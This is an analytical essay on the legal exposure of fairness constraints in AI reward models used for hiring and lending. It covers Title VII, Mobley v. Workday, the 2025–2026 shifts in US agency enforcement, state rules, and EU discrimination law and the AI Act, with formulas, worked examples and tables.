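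If the records reveal group completely, hiding the label achieves nothing. Let $f(x,z)$ be a model that reads a record $x$ and a group label $z$, and suppose that some function $g$ recovers the label, so that $z=g(x)$. Then

$$\tilde f(x)=f(x,g(x))$$

gives every applicant the same score without ever receiving the label. Lipton and colleagues argue that $\tilde f$ should be no less suspect than $f$ under disparate treatment law. A résumé with a telling name comes close to this case.

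They also prove that, for any given pair of selection rates, the most accurate method is to set a separate cutoff for each group. In the admissions data, the ratio of women's to men's admission rates was 71.4 per cent under the ordinary model, and the group-blind method could raise it only to 77.6 per cent. Separate cutoffs could raise it to almost 100 per cent while reducing accuracy by less than one further percentage point. But section 2000e-2(l) forbids separate cutoffs for employment tests.

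Kim replies that lost accuracy and harm to some women are reasons to avoid such a method, but do not make it unlawful. That answers only part of the criticism, since using a model that reconstructs race may still be disparate treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* adds the practical objection that deploying such a model also changes people's incentives, which may worsen the injustice it was meant to correct.

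A short-haired woman whom the model rejected could not win by showing that a man with the same record would have advanced, because he would have received the same score. She would have to argue that the model gave weight to hair length only because of its connection with sex. Her claim would resemble one against an employer who favours a neighbourhood in order to exclude a race, except that the developer meant to help her group. Hellman, in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, argues that equal protection law contains two separate bans on governments, one on treating people differently by race and one on intending to harm. That account might excuse a neutral rule adopted to include people, but it fits less well when the rule rejects some of the best-qualified members of the group.

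### How lenders use protected data

Lenders have dealt with this problem for longer than AI developers. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American financial institutions test their models for discrimination. Many institutions kept protected data away from the people who built the models. A separate team measured the disparities, and at some firms the modellers could not even see the results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

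The usual remedy was to remove one input at a time, retrain, and check whether the disparity shrank. Several participants considered this too weak for complex models, but many firms avoided more effective methods because their lawyers thought that using protected data to train a model risked disparate treatment. Black and colleagues think this fear is overstated.

Some firms were comfortable using the data to choose among models that they had already trained. A few built thousands of candidates and picked the one with the smallest disparity among those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. In the notation for reward models, if $r_1,\dots,r_K$ are the candidates, such a firm picks the one that minimises

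$$\Omega_A(r_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{pref}}(r_k)\le(1+\epsilon)\min_j L_{\text{pref}}(r_j)$$

with $\epsilon$ between 0.01 and 0.02. This makes the same trade-off between fit and disparity as a training penalty, but over a fixed list of models. The distinction weakens as the search grows. At one firm, the measured disparity guided an automated search over model designs, and the lawyers approved because the data stayed at "arm's length" from the training. At another bank, modellers could check a model for bias but only a limited number of times, because unlimited checks would have let them work out the demographic data indirectly.

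One engineer's firm did use adversarial networks to remove bias and found them far more effective than removing inputs. The method is related to the adversary in *GUARD*. Practice therefore varies, and the sample did not include smaller institutions. The study is useful evidence of what cautious lawyers will approve and the risk they perceive, but it does not establish what a court would hold.

### Ranking the constraints by legal exposure

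The table ranks the designs by how easily a rejected applicant could base a disparate treatment claim under Title VII on the developer's use of group labels. This ranking is for cases where the developer finishes training before the model scores any applicants.

| Use of group labels | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a finished model | Very low | Nobody's score changes |
| Swap penalty on names | Low | The model learns to treat names alike, whichever group they suggest |
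| Choosing among trained models | Low to moderate | *Ricci* permits fair design, but race influences the choice |
| Path-specific penalty, one path at a time | Moderate | Weights change because of their link with race, though the developer may have a job-related reason |
| Conditional parity, group hidden | Moderate to high | The model may reweight proxies to equalise groups, but only among people with equal qualifications |
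| Statistical parity, group hidden | High | The target is a proportional outcome, whatever the cause of the gap |
| Any model that corrects scores by group | Very high | This is close to the adjustment that section 2000e-2(l) bans |

The constraints that are safest for an employer if a member of group 1 sues help the applicant from group 0 the least. A name swap leaves most of the gap between the groups, a path-specific penalty leaves some of it, and statistical parity removes all of it.

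A swap penalty doesn't require the race of any real person, only lists of words, which also helps the developer's legal position. The risk rises if the developer penalises only the differences that hurt minority applicants, because the model can then keep differences that favour them.

A path-specific penalty is easiest to defend when the reason for it would hold regardless of race. If an employer's records show that neighbourhood does not predict performance, dropping it improves the model for everyone. The legal risk is much greater if the method corrects individual records when the model is used. Suppose it removes the part of each person's experience that group explains. A member of group 1 with eight years of experience would then count as having six and would score 0.20 lower because of race. An employer would find that very hard to distinguish from adjusting a test score.

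If a parity penalty leads the reward model to close the gap by inferring race from names, the design belongs in the last row of the table. A developer could prevent that inference by adding a swap penalty on names, but the model would then have to close the gap through neighbourhood and other proxies, with the side effects that Lipton and colleagues found.

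## What regulators and courts might accept

Discrimination law applies to decisions about people, such as rejecting an applicant or refusing a loan, and to those who make such decisions or supply the means of making them. No American or European statute sets a mathematical condition for reward models. A developer who brings a swap penalty to zero has proved something about one component of a system, but that does not establish compliance with the law. The reference model may be biased, the employer may write a prompt that the developer never tested, and somebody still chooses how many applicants to interview.

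The constraint can be useful evidence if a lawyer can connect it to the decision. When the applicant from group 0 sues, the employer could rerun the deployed tool on her résumé under other names, using the employer's own prompt and cutoff. If the result stayed the same, she would find it hard to argue that her name caused the rejection, and the penalty would help explain why the name had not affected the result. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an invariance constraint, so one can only infer from existing rules which constraints would help or hurt a defendant.

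### Suppliers and *Mobley v. Workday*

Many employers buy their screening software, and a rejected applicant may want to sue the company that sold it. Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued one such company in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024). He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied to companies that used them.

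Title VII covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The court gave great weight to the degree of automation in reaching this conclusion.

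By the same reasoning, a company that builds an automatic résumé filter on top of a language model is probably in Workday's position. The developer of the underlying model is less comparable to Workday, especially if an employer only asks a chatbot for an opinion and then reads the résumés itself. A developer that trained the reward model and also sells the filter would be in the same position as any other company selling one.

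In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood), she rejected Workday's argument that its liability depends on its customers' liability. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, a supplier is directly liable for its own part in activities that the Act regulates. Not all the plaintiffs live in California, but they allege that Workday designed and ran its tools from its headquarters there. Several of the largest AI developers are also based in California, so plaintiffs could try the same argument against any that sell screening products.

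The same ruling let one plaintiff argue that hiring tools can infer illness from proxies such as "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". A two-year gap in employment could be such a pattern. A constraint covers only the attributes that the developer thought to include. So a developer whose reward model gives the same score to men's and women's names, and who could justify its penalty on gaps against a claim of sex discrimination, might still face a disability claim over that penalty.

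The age discrimination claim has advanced furthest. The court conditionally certified it as a collective action because Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's recommendations to screen applicants (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). In March 2026, Judge Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, as HR Dive reported. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

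These are rulings on whether the claims may proceed. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

#### Bias tests that a supplier keeps secret

A May 2026 ruling on evidence may matter just as much to developers. The plaintiffs asked for the data from Workday's bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request because Workday's attorneys had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler also held that Workday did not give up the privilege by mentioning its tests outside the lawsuit, in a public "AI Fact Sheet".

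Legal privilege protects a supplier whose tests go badly, but it is much less useful when they go well, since a party usually cannot rely on the favourable parts of privileged material in court and keep the rest secret. A developer who wants to use a constraint as evidence should therefore plan from the start to disclose some tests, with the code, data and results, and keep its legal advice separate. If it runs every test through its lawyers, describing the model as "trained for fairness" at trial is unlikely to work.

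Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to demand it from them. The same limit makes parity hard for a supplier to prove. The supplier can show that its reward model satisfied parity in the training data, but it may be unable to compute the selection rates in any real applicant pool, which a disparate impact plaintiff will measure.

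Workday did have to hand over the workforce reports it had filed with the government. It uses its own tools in hiring, and the judge thought the reports were relevant to whether it knew about potential disparities. The EEOC (2026) has since proposed removing its reporting requirements, so plaintiffs in later cases may have no such reports to request.

### What federal agencies will enforce

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made it policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The EEOC no longer pursues disparate-impact claims, and in June 2026 it adopted a national enforcement plan that prioritizes intentional discrimination, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. In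 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money.

Lending and housing agencies have also moved away from disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* lists the CFPB and the housing department (HUD) among the agencies that have rejected or retreated from the theory. HUD cannot overturn *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court decision that protects the theory in housing, but no comparable decision protects it in lending.

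The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, said in August 2026 that it will bring no disparate-impact claims in any context (*Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*). It also decided that section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, gives it no power over discrimination as such. A majority of its commissioners had taken the opposite view in 2022 in a case against a car dealer. The 2026 vote was 2–0, and the FTC also agreed to loosen obligations from three earlier settlements that had relied on statistical evidence of disparities.

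The FTC will still bring disparate treatment claims against lenders, and it will check whether a neutral policy hides an intent to discriminate. For a lender under this enforcement policy, the most useful constraint is a swap penalty, supported by paired tests of the deployed system. Statistical parity addresses disparate impact, a claim the FTC no longer brings. It could do harm if the constrained model learned to lower one group's scores, because that would be disparate treatment of the people in that group.

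#### Guessing race from names and addresses

The FTC also attacks the statistics behind disparate impact cases. It calls the four-fifths rule and even a standard significance test "suspect", and it objects in particular to Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Lenders usually do not record a borrower's race, so analysts use BISG to estimate it from a surname $s$ and a home area $a$:

$$P(g\mid s,a)=\frac{P(g\mid s)\,P(a\mid g)}{\sum_{g'}P(g'\mid s)\,P(a\mid g')}$$

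Here $g$ is the group, and the formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group.

In the applicant example, 80 per cent of group 1 and 30 per cent of group 0 live in the favoured neighbourhood. Suppose the groups are equally large and everyone has a surname that is equally common in both. Someone who lives in the favoured neighbourhood then belongs to group 1 with probability

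$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}\approx0.73$$

and someone who lives elsewhere with probability 0.22. An analyst who assigned each person to the likelier group would put everybody from the favoured neighbourhood in group 1 and everybody else in group 0.

The inferred groups would then differ completely in neighbourhood, which would contribute 0.60 to the measured gap instead of 0.30. They would differ only about half as much as the real groups in everything else, so those other differences would contribute 0.18 instead of 0.35. The analyst would report a gap of 0.78 when the true gap is 0.65.

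This is an extreme case, since real surnames carry information and careful analysts use the probabilities instead of assigning labels. But the FTC's objection has some merit, and it applies to training as well as to lawsuits. A parity penalty that relies on inferred labels partly equalises scores between neighbourhoods instead of races, a problem that a name swap does not have. A developer who uses such a penalty should check the labels against a sample of people who have stated their race.

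#### The Justice Department's reading of Title VII

In a June 2026 opinion addressed to the EEOC, the Office of Legal Counsel accepted any rational business purpose as a justification and presumed that ordinary hiring requirements are job-related. Under the opinion, any alternative the plaintiff proposes must serve the employer equally well, including on cost, and the plaintiff loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

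Under these rules, the employer in the applicant example would hardly need a constraint to defend its use of experience. It might even keep the neighbourhood term by arguing that people who live nearby stay in the job longer. The applicant's proposal to use the model without that term would fail if the employer could raise a reasonable doubt about whether the simpler model selects workers as well.

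A parity penalty, by contrast, could become the evidence against the employer. Under the opinion, even neutral changes are objectionable if they are meant to alter the racial balance, and a parity penalty writes that purpose into the loss function. The opinion also rules out diversity as a business necessity. A developer who removed neighbourhood because job records showed no link to performance would have a much better explanation than one who removed it to narrow the gap, although the two models might be identical. For this audience, the date and wording of the design documents could matter more than the constraint.

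The opinion does not cover age. According to a footnote, age-based disparate impact claims do not raise the same problems because age is not a suspect class in constitutional law. The most advanced claims in *Mobley* therefore fall outside the opinion.

On 6 July 2026 the EEOC acted on the opinion's conclusions by rescinding its 1979 guidelines, which had encouraged voluntary affirmative action, including steps to prevent a disparity before anyone had proved a violation (Ogletree Deakins). An employer that adopted a parity constraint could previously have cited those guidelines in its defence.

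The 1978 selection guidelines, which are being withdrawn, describe three ways to validate a hiring test. An employer can show that scores correlate with performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation for the first method alone, and considers this far more than Title VII demands. But an employer who has met the guidelines can cite that in court. Ogletree Deakins notes that rescission would remove this safe harbour and leave the statute in place. Careful employers would then be less certain how to prove business necessity, while private plaintiffs could sue as before.

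### What private plaintiffs can still claim

None of these actions changes Title VII. The applicant can still sue for disparate impact under section 2000e-2(k), even if the EEOC chooses not to enforce it. Law firms disagree about which agencies the Justice Department's opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, while National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. The opinion does not bind judges, and Djuric (2026) warns in *DOJ concludes disparate-impact liability guidelines under Title VII are unconstitutional* that it cannot protect an employer from liability.

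Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) expects employers to borrow the Justice Department's arguments. The success of those arguments may depend on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act to cases that support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The department's Office of Legal Counsel wants courts to narrow Title VII in the same way.

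Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, rejects the comparison in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She argues that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, whereas Title VII's rule protects workers of every race. She also disputes that the rule pushes employers towards quotas, because it forbids only unjustified disparities. Her example is a trucking company that rejected women because of a test it could not connect to the job, although many of them had already driven trucks successfully. The EEOC settled that case in 2021.

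Burrows has the stronger position in the lower courts for now. The opinion lists high-school graduation requirements among the practices that courts should presume to be job-related, but the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, the employer in that case. But a trial judge has to follow *Griggs* until the Supreme Court changes it. Given *Callais*, the Court may well do that, and an employer's exposure could then fall sharply within a few years.

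Until then, a private plaintiff reverses much of what the agencies prefer. A swap penalty is nearly irrelevant to her disparate impact claim, since most of the gap survives it. A path-specific constraint that keeps experience and removes neighbourhood helps the employer, because less of the remaining gap needs a defence. Conditional parity given experience helps in a similar way. In either case she will ask for evidence that the constraint cannot supply:

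- the selection rates among the people who applied for this job, with the same cutoff that the employer used;
- records showing that experience predicts performance in the job, and that the weight on it is about right;
- the other versions of the model that the developer trained, with the disparity and the predictive accuracy of each.

A developer that kept the third item can show that it searched for a less discriminatory alternative. But the same file will help the plaintiff if it includes an equally accurate version with a smaller disparity that the developer did not adopt.

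A borrower has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that stops testing for disparities because current regulators have lost interest may later have to defend the loans it makes now to different regulators.

Some uses of language models fall outside both theories as courts now apply them. Ralph Richard Banks and three co-authors argue that AI may reinforce inequalities between groups in ways that current doctrine handles poorly (Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026)). A likely example is a chatbot that gives one group slightly worse career advice but makes no decisions.

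### When a fairness constraint looks like deception

Federal agencies may object to a constraint even if nobody has suffered discrimination. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a second policy statement, on the accuracy of AI systems. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the statement carries out Executive Order 14365, a December 2025 order that asked the FTC to explain how its powers override state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

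The argument is that users expect an AI system to aim at the best answer it can give, so a company that steers the outputs towards some other goal without telling them may deceive them, in violation of section 5. The wording reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this even to a company that steers the outputs to comply with a state law. The main example is a system that suppresses a correct result to avoid a disparate outcome for protected groups (Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*).

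Statistical parity is the constraint most exposed to this argument. In the version without group labels, it led the reward model to give people lower scores for living in the favoured neighbourhood. An employer who paid for a ranking of the best candidates would have grounds to complain. A swap penalty is much safer, since few customers expect a ranking to depend on applicants' names.

A developer could also dispute how accuracy is measured. A constraint that lowers agreement with prejudiced annotators may bring the scores closer to the truth, much as Anthis and Veitch found with distorted census labels. To show this, the developer would need outcome data, such as the later performance of people the model recommended.

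Disclosure is the simpler protection. Under the FTC's proposal, truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* advises companies to document competing objectives and how they decided between them. For a reward model, that would mean stating the penalty, the attribute, the weight $\lambda$ and the measured loss of accuracy, though the same document would show a plaintiff how the developer used race.

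The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the FTC that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which outputs are accurate enough, that it goes beyond section 5, and that it cannot override state laws that Congress has left alone. The last point looks strong, because an agency's policy statement does not have the force of a statute. In a footnote to its August statement on disparate impact, the FTC disclaims any effect on state law, but in the July proposal it describes Colorado's AI law as "impliedly preempted" where that law conflicts with federal regulation.

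### State law

Federal agencies cannot repeal state discrimination statutes. In September 2026 the Attorneys General of Massachusetts and 13 other states said that disparate impact remains enforceable under state and federal law, and that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite what Congress passed. Their guidance recommends that organisations collect data as one way to check that their practices are fair. It creates no new duties, but in it the Attorneys General tell employers that state officials will bring cases that the EEOC now declines.

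Colorado went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", a term that covered unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed those rules by July 2026, but the FTC still singled out the revised Act. Colorado's general discrimination statute continues to apply to employers.

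Three other states have rules that bear directly on the applicant's case:

| State | Rule | Probable effect on the choice of constraint |
|---|---|---|
| California | Regulations in force since October 2025 apply employment discrimination law to automated decision systems and make evidence of anti-bias testing, or its absence, relevant to a claim | Any constraint can count in the employer's favour if recent tests of the deployed system show that it worked |
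| Illinois | An amendment in force since January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, or from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class | Removing the neighbourhood path helps, and a name swap alone does not |
| New Jersey | Rules adopted in December 2025 codify disparate impact under the state's discrimination law, including for automated tools | A constraint that narrows an unjustified gap helps, if selection rates confirm it |

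California's rule comes closest to treating a constraint as evidence. A court there can weigh the quality, scope and recency of an employer's tests, their results, and the employer's response. An employer that adds a swap penalty in 2026 and never tests again would get little credit in 2028. The rule is also in tension with the *Mobley* order on privilege, because a company that keeps all its tests secret may have no evidence of testing to offer.

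The Illinois ban on using zip codes "as a proxy" for race does not define "proxy". A reward model that reads a whole résumé may learn to favour certain addresses without anyone having chosen zip codes to stand in for race. If the phrase requires a purpose, the ban adds little to disparate treatment law. If it covers any model whose use of zip codes stands in for race, an employer would be wise to delete addresses or penalise the neighbourhood path. Even then, it would have to check whether the model could infer the neighbourhood from schools or former employers. Statistical parity would be a poor way to comply with the ban, because a model can reach it by giving the address a large weight of the opposite sign.

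State law does not free an employer from *Ricci* or from the federal ban on adjusting test scores. An employer whose constraint lowers one group's scores to satisfy a state's disparate impact rule can still be sued for disparate treatment under Title VII.

### European law

The European Union has not retreated as the United States has. Its directives cover race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation in employment, and distinguish direct from indirect discrimination.

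#### Direct discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. The claimant doesn't have to prove intent, which avoids much of the American dispute about the learned 0.10. If the applicant would have scored higher as a member of group 1, with the rest of her record unchanged, it should matter little whether a programmer or an optimiser introduced the difference.

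An employer usually cannot justify direct discrimination by citing business needs. The main exceptions are genuine occupational requirements and, for age, reasonable employment policy. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different prices based on accurate statistics. The U.S. Supreme Court had reached a similar result for pensions in *Manhart*.

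A swap constraint therefore helps in Europe at least as much as in America. A parity constraint that deducts 0.55 from every member of group 1 would probably be direct discrimination. EU law permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but the Court of Justice has rejected schemes that give one group automatic and unconditional priority, and a fixed score deduction creates an automatic preference.

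American and EU law also treat age differently. The reward model in the example adds 0.01 for each year of an applicant's age. The American age statute protects only people aged 40 and over, and it does not prohibit preferring an older person to a younger one. The EU directive also protects the young, so the employer would have to justify even this small age term, which would remain if the score were made invariant to race.

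The European case closest to the neighbourhood term is *CHEZ* (2015). A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters about six metres up, too high for customers to read, in a mainly Roma district, and at eye level elsewhere. It said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons connected with ethnic origin, and could be indirect discrimination otherwise. It left the decision to the Bulgarian court. The woman who sued was not Roma, but she ran a shop in the district and suffered the same disadvantage.

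Her success on that point matters for a reward model that favours a neighbourhood. In the example, one in five members of group 1 lives outside the favoured area, and after *CHEZ* they might be able to complain about the neighbourhood term alongside members of group 0. A constraint that compared only the two groups' average scores would not reveal their loss.

#### Indirect discrimination and proportionality

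Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral criterion puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it. The directives set no numerical threshold such as four-fifths. The justification must pass a proportionality test, which requires the criterion to serve a legitimate aim and to be appropriate and necessary for achieving it.

Suppose the employer wants workers who will stay for several years, which is a legitimate aim. Using neighbourhood is appropriate only if it predicts who stays. It is necessary only if no less harmful method would work about as well, such as asking applicants about their plans or checking how long they stayed in previous jobs.

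This test resembles the American sequence of business necessity and less discriminatory alternative, but the burden of proof is different. Once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to justify the criterion, which includes showing that it is necessary. In America, the plaintiff has to show that there is a less discriminatory alternative.

The difference could decide a case about the weight $\lambda$. Suppose a developer trains two reward models. The first has a gap of 0.65 between the groups, and its scores correlate at 0.40 with later job performance. The second has a gap of 0.35 and a correlation of 0.39. The Office of Legal Counsel would say the second is not equally effective, so a plaintiff who relied on it should lose. A European employer who chose the first model would have to explain why a 0.01 improvement in correlation made the larger disadvantage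 necessary, and would probably struggle.

A developer who supplies European employers should keep all the models it trained and record why it chose the one it did. A path-specific constraint helps if its allowed paths match criteria that the employer can justify one by one. A swap constraint is irrelevant to most indirect discrimination claims.

#### Conditional parity as evidence

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell found that European courts decide what counts as a disadvantage case by case, often by intuition. They argued that developers cannot build this judgement into software but can give judges consistent numbers. They recommended conditional demographic disparity, a measure based on conditional parity, as a common statistical starting point for discrimination cases.

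Demographic disparity exists when a group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people accepted:

$$DD=\frac{\text{group members rejected}}{\text{all rejected}}-\frac{\text{group members accepted}}{\text{all accepted}}$$

The conditional version computes this separately within strata, such as levels of experience. A common way to summarise it is an average weighted by the number of applicants $n_i$ in each stratum:

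$$CDD=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i\,DD_i$$

Take the employer who advanced 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. Women were 70 of the 120 people rejected and 30 of the 80 accepted, so the disparity is 58.3 − 37.5 = 20.8 percentage points. Now suppose that experience divided the applicants like this:

| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Women's share of the rejected | Women's share of the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
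| More experienced | 45 of 60 | 21 of 28 | 31.8% | 31.8% |
| Less experienced | 5 of 40 | 9 of 72 | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| All applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 58.3% | 37.5% |

The disparity is zero within each stratum, so the overall difference arises entirely because fewer of the women had much experience and the employer weighted experience heavily. A judge can see from this table that the case depends on whether that weight is justified. The statistics do not show whether it is, and Wachter and colleagues do not want the question decided by statistics.

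A developer should give the court the difference in each stratum as well as the average. If women were 20 points worse off in one stratum and 20 points better off in another of the same size, the average difference would be zero, even though both differences might need explaining. Narrowly defined strata contain few people, though, so chance alone can produce large differences.

Training a reward model to satisfy conditional parity makes a low disparity more likely, but the measured disparity is weaker evidence if the developer computes it on the training data. It is more persuasive when measured on the employer's own applicants, using strata that somebody justified beforehand. A claimant will ask why the developer stratified by experience but not by, say, the reason for an employment gap.

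In a companion article, *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), the same three researchers divide fairness measures into those that preserve existing inequalities and those that can change them. Measures of the first kind use past decisions as the standard and test only whether a model reproduces them equally well for every group. The researchers argue that using such a measure to make decisions needs a justification under EU law, because that law is meant to achieve real as well as formal equality. FARO's constraints, which equalise agreement with annotators, appear to belong to the first kind. If annotators undervalue women with employment gaps, a model that agrees with them equally often about men and women will undervalue those women too.

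#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or assess people's creditworthiness are classed as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

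The Act does not choose a fairness measure, so any of the constraints could count as a remedy if it suits the bias the provider found. A provider whose data show that annotators mark down women's names could use a swap penalty. The same penalty would look inadequate if an examination of the data had found that most of the gap came through addresses. The provider needs the examination, the reason for choosing the remedy, and test results from before and after applying it.

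Parity and path-specific penalties require data on people's race, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 10(5) of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective, and must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. A swap penalty on invented résumés uses no real person's race data, which makes it harder to argue that real race labels are necessary. The provider's best answer is that swaps cannot reveal a disparity that arises through experience or address.

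A general-purpose reward model is not a hiring system just because someone might use it for hiring. But a company that turns a chatbot trained with the reward model into a screening product takes on the provider's duties, and it will need information about the reward model that only the original developer has. As in *Mobley*, the developer is then likely to face legal pressure through its customers.

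As adopted, the Act applied these duties to hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties until December 2027 at the latest and extending the permission for sensitive data to other AI systems and models. A provider therefore has to check which version governs its product. The directives on direct and indirect discrimination apply in the meantime. Meeting the AI Act's duties would not defeat a claim under those directives, though the records that Article 10 requires may be the best evidence either side has.
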